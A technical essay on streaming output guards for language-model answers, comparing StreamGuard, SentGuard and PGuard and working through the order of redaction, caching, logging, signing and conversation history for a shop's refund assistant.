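A partial answer has no obvious label. Suppose a harmful answer begins with "The best way to do this is". The words are innocent, and a harmless answer could begin the same way. Developers have tried at least three ways to label such an opening:

- Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which the company trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, give it the label of the finished answer, so this opening counts as harmful.
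- Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard with openly available weights, learns to find the first point at which the text has become unsafe, so this opening counts as safe.
- StreamGuard gives it a number between 0 and 1 for the harm that is likely to follow.

This description of the three comes from *Predict, Don't React* by Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), who built StreamGuard. They object that the first method teaches a guard to distrust words such as "The" whenever they open a harmful answer. Li and colleagues instead describe the constitutional classifiers as typically needing complete outputs. The account by Kavumba and colleagues is more plausible, because training on partial outputs would serve little purpose in a system that needs complete ones.

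To produce StreamGuard's training labels, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models continue each partial answer four times. Another guard scored the 16 completed answers, and the label was the average:

risk(partial answer) = (1/16) Σ harm(partial answer + continuation m), for m = 1 to 16

If a quarter of the continuations were fully harmful and the rest harmless, the label would be 0.25. The sampling happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard reads the user's prompt and the text so far and returns a score. The guards the researchers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

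They compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the unsafe sentence. The versions with 8 billion parameters gave these results:

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm by the end of the unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Later alarm | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| No alarm | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on a separate set of harmless answers | 4.5% | 4.6% |

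StreamGuard missed about 40 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. This is a real improvement but weak evidence that prediction caused it, because the two guards also differ in base model and training data. The test is also poorly suited to showing whether prediction helps. In 91% of the answers, the unsafe sentence is the first one, so there is hardly any earlier text to predict it from. And an alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence, but if the output isn't buffered, the user may have read nearly all of the sentence by then.

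The results at other sizes are mixed. The smallest StreamGuard did better than the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream on both on-time alarms and false alarms. StreamGuard with 3 billion parameters raised more alarms on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream with 4 billion (92.4% against 91.0%), but also more false alarms (6.0% against 4.9%). A guard that reacts to what an answer might become will sometimes stop a harmless one. In a related experiment, basing the labels on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of their average raised on-time alarms from 92.6% to 95.1% and false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%.

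Complete answers are still easier to judge than partial ones. Across six benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard for complete answers had an average F1 of 83.6, compared with 80.4 for the streaming version and 81.9 for StreamGuard.

### Tokens or sentences

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable decision and that a guard should judge whole sentences. Their system collects each sentence in a buffer. While the model writes the next one, the guard reads the user's question and the answer so far, and the system shows the buffered sentence only if the guard clears it. The researchers trained the guard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the point where an answer first turns unsafe.

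A simulation estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to an answer, but running the checks while the model kept generating added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model generated text faster than the guard could check it, and the added delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. Checks could take longer on a busy server.

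Yu and colleagues also measured how many unsafe answers each guard detected within two sentences, and how many safe answers it flagged at any point:

| Benchmark | Detected: SentGuard | Detected: Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | False alarms: SentGuard | False alarms: Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
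| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

SentGuard detected more on every benchmark, with an average of 90.5%. The claim that token-level guards raise more false alarms has less support. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised fewer than SentGuard on XSTest and WildGuardTest. Yu and colleagues also built StreamSafe and trained SentGuard on data from the same source. Without StreamSafe, average false alarm rates are nearly the same, at 8.1% for SentGuard and 8.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

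The comparison does not isolate the effect of sentences either, because the two guards had different training. Better evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who also trained SentGuard on complete answers only and still ran it sentence by sentence. On WildGuardTest, it detected 61.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 88.7% after training on partial answers as well. Together with the results for the Streaming Content Monitor, this suggests that training on unfinished text matters a great deal for both token-level and sentence-level guards. It is still unclear which of the two is more accurate. Sentences have a practical advantage for delivery, because the system can hold one back without the user noticing much delay.

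Stopping early also saves computing time. SentGuard needed 5% to 27% of an unsafe answer's tokens to detect it, depending on the benchmark, and saved 64 to 451 tokens per answer. The saving is small for a service like the shop's, where almost all answers are harmless.

All these systems look for content such as violence or instructions for crimes. None of the tests covers a wrong refund deadline or a private staff note, so the figures measure how well a guard can keep up with a stream but not how well it would protect the shop.

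### Reading the question, and a cheap first stage

StreamGuard, SentGuard and the Streaming Content Monitor all judge the answer together with the user's prompt. The shop's guard needs to do the same. If someone asks in the chat whether the parcel went to 12 Mill Lane, the answer "Yes, that's right" confirms the address without repeating it, so a guard that reads only the answer can't detect the disclosure.

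Checking every token with a separate model takes a lot of computation, so some designs reuse the answering model's own computation. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reads the model's internal activations as it processes the prompt and writes the answer. A small added network turns these activations into risk scores without changing the model's output, and the verdict on the user's request is ready before the answer begins. On a model with 122 billion parameters, this added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time.

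The operator can save more computation by scoring the answer only once every few tokens, since harmful content usually takes a phrase or a passage. Some versions of *PGuard* still update their memory of the answer at every token, so the skipped tokens count towards the next score.

Alibaba also describes a cascade in which this lightweight guard scores everything and passes only flagged content to a slower external reasoning model. During the second check, the stream could pause at the last cleared sentence. If the first stage flagged 2% of answers and the second took 1.5 seconds, the average delay would be 0.03 seconds, although users with flagged answers would notice the full 1.5-second pause. If the stream continued instead, the second check would be another asynchronous filter.

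PGuard's approach requires access to the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it. A company that uses a model through a provider's API would have to use a guard that checks the text instead.

### What each check has to wait for

The shop can check an answer's secrecy label before it can run its other kind of check, because the label depends on the context, which is complete before the model writes its first token. In the private chat, the recipient is the customer. If the context holds only the ticket, the help page and the customer's order history, the exit test passes and the whole answer may stream. If it also holds a staff note that the customer may not read, the test fails before any of the answer appears, and the shop can remove the note and start again.

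A model may write some text, request another tool and then continue writing. The text before the request keeps its label, because it cannot depend on data the model had not yet read. The shop's code has to calculate a new label for everything after the tool result.

Streamed text can still mislead a support customer if the model writes "I've refunded your order" before requesting the refund, because the claim may turn out to be false. The shop should hold text about an action until the tool has reported success. OpenAI can also stream a tool call's arguments piece by piece. An amount that begins with "4" may become €4, €40 or €400, so the tool guard has to wait for the event that marks the arguments as complete.

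| Check | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|
| Secrecy label | Before the first token |
| Exact protected text | When the last character of the text arrives |
| Support for a claim | At the end of the claim, usually a sentence |
| Contradiction between two sentences | At the end of the second sentence |
| Whether the answer addresses the request | At the end of the answer |

Checking whether each sentence is supported is fast enough to do during streaming. One of the more accurate detectors described earlier took 81 milliseconds per answer, while the model in the example takes 400 milliseconds to write a sentence. Microsoft's groundedness check in this interface works only with streaming and can report where an unsupported passage begins and ends. Semantic entropy requires several versions of an answer, so it is poorly suited to streaming.

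Contradictions are harder to handle because the guard can detect one only when the second statement arrives, after the customer has seen the first. If the guard passes the false sentence "Your refund takes two days" and the model later writes, correctly, "Refunds take ten days", blocking the second sentence leaves the customer with only the false one.

Redaction has a similar weakness. In a stream, the customer receives "We sent your refund" before the model writes that the bank rejected it. If the guard then removes the rejection because it is private, it cannot take back the first sentence, which is now misleading. If the last check finds that the answer doesn't address the request, the shop can only add to the answer.

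The shop can therefore combine the designs within one reply. The system can send greetings and general explanations after a quick check, but hold any sentence with a date, an amount or a statement about a completed action until that sentence passes the support check. If several such sentences depend on each other, holding the whole answer is safer.

### Correcting and withdrawing text

Some output filters can also rewrite an answer. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Polish language models with a module that combines symbolic filters and trained classifiers to filter output for safety and correct it. Correction is straightforward while the system holds the whole answer. If the system releases one sentence at a time, the module could change the sentence in the buffer but not the ones already sent. If the customer has already read "Good news, this will be quick",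 changing the next sentence from two days to ten makes the reply confusing. A service that checks and sends each sentence separately therefore has good reason to turn off automatic correction and limit its guard to allowing a sentence or stopping the answer.

Stopping a stream leaves a partial answer on the screen. Azure marks the end of a blocked stream with a special finish reason, and the shop's chat window should use it to tell the customer that the answer is incomplete. Otherwise the customer might take "You can keep the parcel" as the whole answer when the next sentence would have explained the conditions.

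For the asynchronous filter, Microsoft advises developers to remove text that the application has already displayed. This can limit the damage, because a customer who was looking elsewhere may never see the text, and nobody can copy it from the chat later. But removal can only compensate for a delivery that has already happened. The customer may have read the staff note or taken a screenshot. A program that receives the answer may have acted on the first half within milliseconds, and a chat window that displays images as they arrive may already have contacted another website.

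The right repair depends on the error. If the answer gives a wrong deadline, a visible correction works better than silently deleting the sentence, because a customer who has read "two days" will go on expecting the money by then. The system should remove a private staff note from the screen, but the shop should still treat the incident as a disclosure, however briefly the note was visible.

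## The order of redaction, signing, logging and storage

Besides posting a reply on the ticket, the shop's system may save it in a cache, a log and the conversation history. A guard changes only the copies made after it runs, so the order of these steps determines which version each store keeps.

### A cache that kept what the guard removed

The nr-llm extension connects TYPO3, a content management system for websites, to language models. Its developer, Netresearch, publishes its design decisions and corrected one of them after a day. *ADR-085* (18 July 2026) added an output guard that, among other things, masks access keys that a model has repeated in its answer.

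nr-llm wraps each call to a model in nested layers, a design that Netresearch's *ADR-026* (2026) introduced. The request passes inwards through the layers to the model, and the answer passes back out through them in reverse. Each layer has a number, and the highest number is outermost. The guard started at 115 and moved to 90 on 19 July. The table follows an answer that contains an access key.

| Stop on the way out | Order of 18 July | Order of 19 July |
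|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model returns the key | The model returns the key |
| 2 | Layers for failures, usage and budget (20–75) | The same layers (20–75) |
| 3 | Ordinary cache (100) | **Guard masks the key (90)** |
| 4 | Idempotency store saves the key (105) | Ordinary cache (100) |
| 5 | Telemetry records the call (110) | Idempotency store saves the masked answer (105) |
| 6 | **Guard masks the key (115)** | Telemetry records the call (110) |
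| 7 | The caller gets the masked answer | The caller gets the masked answer |

Netresearch's *ADR-063* (2026) describes the idempotency store, which saves answers to requests that a developer has marked with an identifier. A second request with the same identifier gets the saved answer instead of a new one. The store kept answers for 24 hours, possibly in a cache that several servers shared. Only requests with an identifier were affected, because the ordinary cache cannot hold chat answers.

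A test that checked only the returned text would not have detected the mistake, because even saved answers passed through the outermost guard before reaching the caller.

Netresearch originally put the guard outermost so that telemetry, the layer that records how each call went, would finish before the guard decided and would not count a denial as a failure of the model provider. In the new position, a denial passes out through the telemetry layer as an error, so Netresearch marks the guard's errors and telemetry records those calls as successful. How telemetry records denials can also affect the order of backup providers, because operators can let nr-llm reorder them by a health score in which success counts four times as much as speed. If telemetry counted denials as failures and the guard denied 10% of a provider's answers, that provider's score would fall by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to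 1.

The new guard also improved retries. The old guard sat outside the idempotency store, so when it retried a request with an identifier, the store returned the same faulty answer. The new guard sits inside the store, so a retry reaches the model.

The drawback of the new order is that the guard no longer checks saved answers when the system reuses them. If the shop added a rule at noon, an answer saved at 11 a.m. could still go out under the old rules until 11 a.m. the next day. An answer that was fine for a private email could also reappear on the public ticket if both requests carried the same identifier. GitHub includes a short digest of the guard's policy in the cache key for the memory its agents share between runs, so old entries no longer match after the policy changes. The shop could add both a policy digest and the sink to its own key.

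Moving the guard did not affect streamed answers, which bypass the layers and are never saved in the idempotency store. Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026) added a check at the end of the stream that can record a leaked key but cannot take it back. *ADR-088* (2026) then added live masking, which holds back the last 128 bytes, but a denial still cannot stop a stream.

Order also mattered in live masking. If the software masked the first half of a key and then appended the second half to the masked text, the pattern would no longer match and the second half would be delivered unmasked. The software therefore reapplies the patterns to the original text as each chunk arrives. The first version also left everything after the first 50 kilobytes unmasked. Netresearch corrected this on 19 July too.

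### What to log when a guard intervenes

Suppose the guard removes the customer's address from a reply, and two weeks later the shop wants to know whether the stranger's comment caused the address to appear. An investigator needs the original draft and the reason for the removal. But a log of original drafts puts all the passages the filter removed in one place, and in many companies more people can read the logs than the customer records.

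A log can accidentally store the private data that a filter was meant to block. A guide to Strands Agents, a library for building agents, shows developers how to test a guard without blocking anything. Its sample code prints the first 100 characters of whatever the guard would have blocked, which is enough for a complete home address. The logged reason for a block can also leak data, as in "blocked because the reply contains 12 Mill Lane". Netresearch's *ADR-058* (2026) specifies that telemetry stores only the type of an error and never its message, because messages can contain pieces of a prompt.

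Defaults vary. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a widely used monitoring standard that records model names, token counts and durations but leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless a developer turns them on. Posit's *LLM Gateway telemetry* describes a product that records the full text of prompts and answers unless someone restricts it. The shop has at least five options:

| What the log keeps | What it allows later | What it rules out |
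|---|---|---|
| Rule, verdict and time only | Counting blocks and finding a rule that fires too often | Judging whether a block was right |
| The redacted reply | Seeing what the customer received | Seeing what the guard removed |
| A hash of the original | Confirming that a text found elsewhere is the blocked one | Reading the original |
| An encrypted copy that few people can open | Judging false alarms, reconstructing attacks, releasing a draft after approval | Keeping private data in a single place |
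| The original in the ordinary log | The same | Controlling who reads it |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. It protects a long, unpredictable text well but a home address poorly, because anyone can hash every address in a town of 50,000 households in under a second and look for a match. The shop should use a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and store the key separately from the log.

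The sample output in the Strands guide shows why metadata alone may not be enough. A user asks for help with explosives, the model refuses, and the guard also flags the refusal, but someone who saw only "topic policy: blocked" would count this as a success.

Netresearch's *ADR-064* (2026) defines four levels for how much content operators can choose to keep: none, metadata, redacted and full. The default is metadata, and the suggested retention period is 30 days. At the redacted level, the software masks common kinds of secret and email addresses and cuts the text at 2,000 characters, so an investigator may lose the end of a long answer. Netresearch warns that this does not reliably remove personal information. The setting covers the results of quality tests and security scans. Conversation history, added later, stores prompts and replies in full because the model has to read them again.

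Restricting access to a copy works only if code enforces the restriction. Netresearch designed each conversation to belong to a user, but its *ADR-091* (2026) reports that the software never checked ownership. Anyone with a conversation's identifier could read and continue it.

When nr-llm's guard requires human approval for an answer, the error it raises includes the guard's name and the reason but not the answer itself. A reviewer who decides the answer is acceptable therefore has no copy to release. Akka's *Streaming and flow control*, a vendor's guide, describes a system that writes the refusal, the rule behind it and the withheld text to its record in one transaction, so the reason and the evidence cannot become separated. That record then needs the same protection as the withheld data.

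The shop can often avoid a second copy. If the guard removed an address because it matched the customer record, the log can keep the redacted reply and a pointer to that version of the record. An investigator with access to customer records can then restore the address, while everyone else sees only the redacted reply. This doesn't work for a paraphrased staff note, where the exact words matter, so an encrypted copy with a short retention period is the better choice there.

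An investigator also needs to know how the system produced the text. GitHub logs activity at each boundary between components: network destinations at the firewall, details of each model request at a proxy, and tool calls at the gateway. A log of final answers could show that the address appeared, but not which comment the agent had read beforehand.

Developers using NVIDIA's NeMo Relay, software for monitoring and controlling agents' calls, can register a guard that cleans model responses. NVIDIA's *Function register_llm_sanitize_response_guardrail* specifies that the guard rewrites only the recorded copy, so the customer would still receive the address while the log showed a clean reply. This is the reverse of Netresearch's mistake, and it would mislead an investigator more.

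### Recording before anything leaves the system

Designers of fault-tolerant systems follow a rule called output commit. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must save enough information to recover the state it is sending from. The rule is needed because computers inside the system can return to an earlier state after a crash, but a bank or a customer cannot.

Many such systems save only their inputs and repeat the calculation after a crash. This fails with an LLM because its output is partly random, so it may request a different refund the second time. The shop therefore has to save the model's output as well as its input.

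For a tool call, the rule means writing down the intent before the call and the result after it. NeMo Relay comes close to this. According to NVIDIA, it runs checks that can refuse the call, changes the request, emits a start event with sensitive values removed, and then executes the call. But NVIDIA also says that events are cleaned in a queue, which doesn't delay the call. A crash could therefore destroy the start event after the payment has gone out. That risk is acceptable for monitoring, but the shop should issue a refund only after the entry is saved to disk.

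The entry also needs an idempotency key, the kind of identifier that nr-llm uses for repeated requests. Ripple's *Idempotency* gives the rules for a payments service:

- If the original request succeeded, a repeat gets the saved response and no money moves.
- If the original is still in progress, the service refuses the repeat and asks the client to try again later.
- If the original failed, the service forgets the key, so a repeat is safe.
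- If the details differ from the original, the service rejects the request.

The last rule would help if the shop's assistant restarted after a crash and requested €400 instead of €40 under the same key. nr-llm's own store offers weaker protection, because it does not catch two identical requests that arrive at the same moment, and clearing the cache erases its record of earlier requests. With text, the worst result is a second answer, but the shop could issue a second refund, so it has to rely on the payment company's keys.

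### A crash at each step

Suppose the shop's server can fail at any point while it handles the €40 refund. The system holds the refund and the reply as staged writes until each has passed its checks.

| When the server fails | What the log shows | What to do after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| During the lookups | The ticket | Start again |
| After recording the intent, before the request | Intent, no result | Send the request with the recorded key |
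| After the payment, before recording the result | Intent, no result | Send the request with the recorded key |
| After recording the result, before the reply passes | Payment confirmed | Write and check a new reply |
| After the guard's verdict, before storing the final reply | Payment confirmed, verdict | Write and check a new reply |
| After storing the final reply, before posting | Reply ready to post | Post the stored text |
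| After posting, before recording the post | Reply ready to post | Look for the reply on the ticket, and post it only if it is missing |

Two of these cases leave the same log, although the customer has been paid in only one of them. The shop can safely resend the request with the same key in both cases, because this will either pay the customer or return the earlier confirmation. Without a key, the shop would have to ask the payment company what happened or risk paying €80. A new key created after the restart would give no protection. The original key also stops working once the payment company deletes it, so the shop should recover promptly and send older cases to staff.

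If the system fails after logging the verdict but before storing the reply, the log contains an approval for text that has been lost. Any new draft needs its own verdict, since it may differ from the approved one. Storing the verdict and the final reply in a single transaction prevents this problem.

If the forum does not accept idempotency keys, posting is harder to retry safely than paying. The shop can include a reference number in each reply and search the ticket for that number before retrying.

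If the guard itself crashes, a system that fails closed withholds the reply even though the refund has already gone through. The log should therefore mark the ticket as refunded but unanswered, so staff can tell the customer.

### Blocked answers in the conversation history

Most agents keep the conversation history and send it to the model with every new message. If a blocked reply stays in that history and the customer asks the assistant to repeat its last answer, the model still has the address in its context, and the output guard has to catch the same leak a second time.

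Current libraries differ on when to save messages to the conversation history. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library tells developers to add the user's message and the model's answer only after both have passed. Otherwise, a blocked message goes back to the model on every later turn. OpenAI's *Sessions* states that the company's separate Agents SDK saves new messages after each run completes. OpenAI's *Releases* lists a fix that rolls back changes to the history when a guardrail trips, so earlier versions probably left some blocked material there.

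When an Amazon Bedrock guardrail blocks something, the Strands Agents library replaces the user's message in the history so that it does not cause later questions to fail as well. The default replacement is "[User input redacted.]", according to the library's reference page. The library can also replace the model's output, but this option is off by default, so whatever the model service returned stays in the history unless a developer turns it on.

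Redaction can also overwrite the wrong message. In Strands agents with long-term memory, the memory component added its own message after the user's, and the library redacted the added message, leaving the blocked question in place. The developer giulio-leone proposed a fix.

nr-llm saves the user's message before it calls the model and the reply afterwards. Netresearch's *ADR-083* (2026) explains that a failed call then still leaves an honest record of the question. When the guard denies an answer, the reply should never reach the history, but the question remains and goes back to the model next time. OpenAI's advice and Netresearch's practice conflict only because one store serves two purposes. A log should contain the question however the run ended, whereas the model's memory should contain only what it may safely read again.

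Removing the whole turn can cause a different error. Suppose the assistant pays the refund and the guard then blocks its reply. If the library rolls the history back to the start of the run, the model has no record of the payment and may request a second refund when the customer next asks about the money. Code should replace the blocked reply in the history with a short factual entry recording that the shop refunded €40 and withheld a reply.

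After the guard removes the address from a reply, the tool results in the history may still contain the customer record it came from, along with the stranger's comment. The model can then include the address in another reply, worded differently. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or deleting stored memory that an agent no longer needs, partly to stop the agent from reusing tool results from earlier sessions.

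Audit features can reintroduce blocked text. OpenAI's *Results and state* lists raw model responses and guardrail results among the details available from a run. A developer who saves all of these for auditing also saves the draft that the guardrail rejected. That draft is useful in an access-restricted log but not in a database that feeds the next conversation.

When the blocked reply was meant for another agent, the error message becomes part of the history. Redpanda returns an error to an agent even if its guardrail only anonymised the output. The error message contains the anonymised text, and the agent's software records the turn as failed. Netresearch counts a denial as a successful call because it measures whether the provider responded, while Redpanda measures whether the agent got a usable reply.

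### Watermarks, signatures and notices

A log serves the shop, but some marks are for the people and programs that receive the reply. A text watermark has to come first, because it lies in the model's choice of words. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a favoured and an unfavoured half before each token, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens. If g of T tokens are favoured, the score is

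z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text should have a z-score near 0. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured by the watermark, the z-score is 4.2, which about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach. If a later rewrite replaces half of the tokens with unmarked ones, the expected count of favoured tokens falls to 115 and the z-score to 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. Short replies also score lower, even without editing. At the original rate, a 60-token reply has 39 favoured tokens and a z-score of 2.3.

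Removing one address does little damage to the watermark, but a full rewrite by a model that doesn't watermark its output can erase it. The fixed sentences that the shop's code inserts have no watermark. If the shop depends on a watermark, the model that makes the last substantial rewrite has to apply it.

A cryptographic signature must come after the last edit. The signer computes it from the exact text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed. Any later edit invalidates the signature, including a redaction, a corrected link or an added line at the bottom.

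Signing too early is also a security problem. If the shop signs a draft that the guard then denies, anyone who obtains the signed copy can prove that the forbidden text came from the shop. The component that releases replies should hold the signing key and sign only text with a current approval from the guard. The signature also has to stay with the reply, but a customer who copies plain text from a forum usually doesn't copy the signature.

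The simplest mark is a visible notice. GitHub's workflows can add a footer to whatever an agent creates. The footer identifies the workflow and links to the run that produced the content. The shop should add a footer like this before signing, and the link should lead to a page that does not show the original draft.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not handling refunds. Providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that use them, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A 30-day retention period, like nr-llm's default, would therefore be too short. The Act does not require the full text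 of every answer, so a log of events, verdicts and references can be compatible with data protection law.

The Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make the output detectable as artificial in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing and systems that do not substantially change what the user supplied. It does not prescribe a watermark or a signature for text. People who deal with a chatbot must also be able to tell that it is one, unless this is obvious.

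As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the marking duty and most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. They also gave generative systems already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The marking duty would therefore cover all generative systems a year before the first high-risk logging duties begin. Only the amended text in the EU's Official Journal is binding, so companies should confirm their dates there.

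### A recommended order

For the shop's refund, the following order satisfies these constraints:

1. Save the ticket, the labels of everything the model reads, and references to the records.
2. Check the refund request, write the intent and its key to disk, pay, and record the result.
3. Generate the reply, with a watermark if the shop uses one.
4. Run the label check, redact, and run the support check on what remains.
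5. Apply formatting and the AI notice, then search the finished text once more for protected strings.
6. Sign the text.
7. Store the signed reply and its verdict in one transaction. Put any original that the shop needs in the restricted store.
8. Post the stored text and record that it has appeared.
9. Add the posted text to the conversation history, and let caches save only this version.

If disputes are likely or an investigator must be able to examine the guard's failures, the system should instead save an encrypted original before step 4, because a crash in the guard would otherwise destroy the evidence. If staff approve replies, the system must also put the draft in protected storage before they see it and sign the reply only after they decide.

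When rules change often, checking replies both before storage and again when they are read from the cache is worth the extra time. For a question about opening hours, where no tool changes anything and a lost reply does little harm, the shop can write its logs in the background so that the customer doesn't have to wait for them.

A streamed answer cannot follow this order, because delivery begins before the text is complete. The system can record the start of the stream, check and log each sentence before sending it, and sign the whole text at the end. If the guard stops the stream partway, the history should contain the part the customer saw, with a note that the answer is incomplete.
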